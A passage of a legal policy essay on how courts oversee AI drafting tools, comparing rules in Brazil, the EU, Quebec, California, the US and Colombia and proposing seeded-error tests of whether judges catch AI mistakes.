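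The proposal can meet the objection that parties are entitled to a judge's decision, because a court could require an institutional process in addition to the judge's review. A more serious objection is that strict evidence requirements could block tools that would improve on a poor existing process, such as the Los Angeles court's review of debt claims. Green's test should therefore compare review with the tool to current practice, instead of requiring near-perfect detection.

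Government approval could also threaten judicial independence, because the government is often a party in court and could influence which software judges use. A judicial council could approve the tools instead, provided it published its evidence.

Green criticizes existing rules persuasively, but his claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is too broad for courts. Reviewers in both Dane County and the Los Angeles trial corrected some of their tools' mistakes. Whether review works depends on the task, the time available and the design, so a court should have to test its own review arrangements.

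### Which rules require anything measurable

| Rule | Legal force | Main duty concerning review | Record or disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, Resolution 615 | Binding on courts | Judge must interpret, check and revise | Automatic internal record; mention in the ruling is optional |
| EU AI Act | Binding from December 2027 for court systems | Software must allow effective oversight | Logs; notice to people affected |
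| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Binding now, with exceptions | Human involvement must be meaningful | Information about fully automated decisions |
| Quebec guidelines | Recommendations | Judge should check everything against its source | None required |
| California rule and standard | Binding for staff; advisory when judges decide cases | Reasonable steps to check output | Disclosure if AI wrote the whole document |
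| US federal interim guidance | Advice | Independent verification | Consider disclosure |
| Colombia, T-323 of 2024 | Constitutional Court ruling | Judge must verify and not be replaced | How and where the judge used AI |

Only Brazil and the EU require records that could support regular measurement, and both focus on the software. Providers of high-risk systems in the EU will have to state how accurate those systems are, and Brazilian courts must use logs, where technically possible, to assess the accuracy of theirs. Neither set of rules requires a court to find out how many wrong drafts its judges approve.

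Brazil also requires courts to report "adverse events" within 72 hours of discovering them. The definition covers incidents that harm the system's operation, data security or the provision of services. An order based on a nonexistent witness might qualify, but the resolution does not mention errors in rulings. A court would also have nothing to report if its judges never noticed such errors.

The Quebec guidelines include a checklist item on whether the judge formed their own analysis before consulting the tool and kept a record of it. An auditor could compare that record with the final ruling to see whether the AI had changed the judge's mind. But the checklist is optional and has no legal force.

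Brazil could require better evidence without rewriting the resolution, because its national committee already has the power to set the method for audits. The committee could tell courts to test reviewers with seeded errors and report combined detection and false alarm rates, without identifying individual judges. In the EU, the 2026 amendment requires the Commission to request technical standards for high-risk systems without undue delay. A standard for Article 14 could require providers to test whether typical users catch the system's mistakes under realistic time limits. Each court would have to repeat the test with its own judges and caseload, since a provider cannot know how much time those judges will have for each file.
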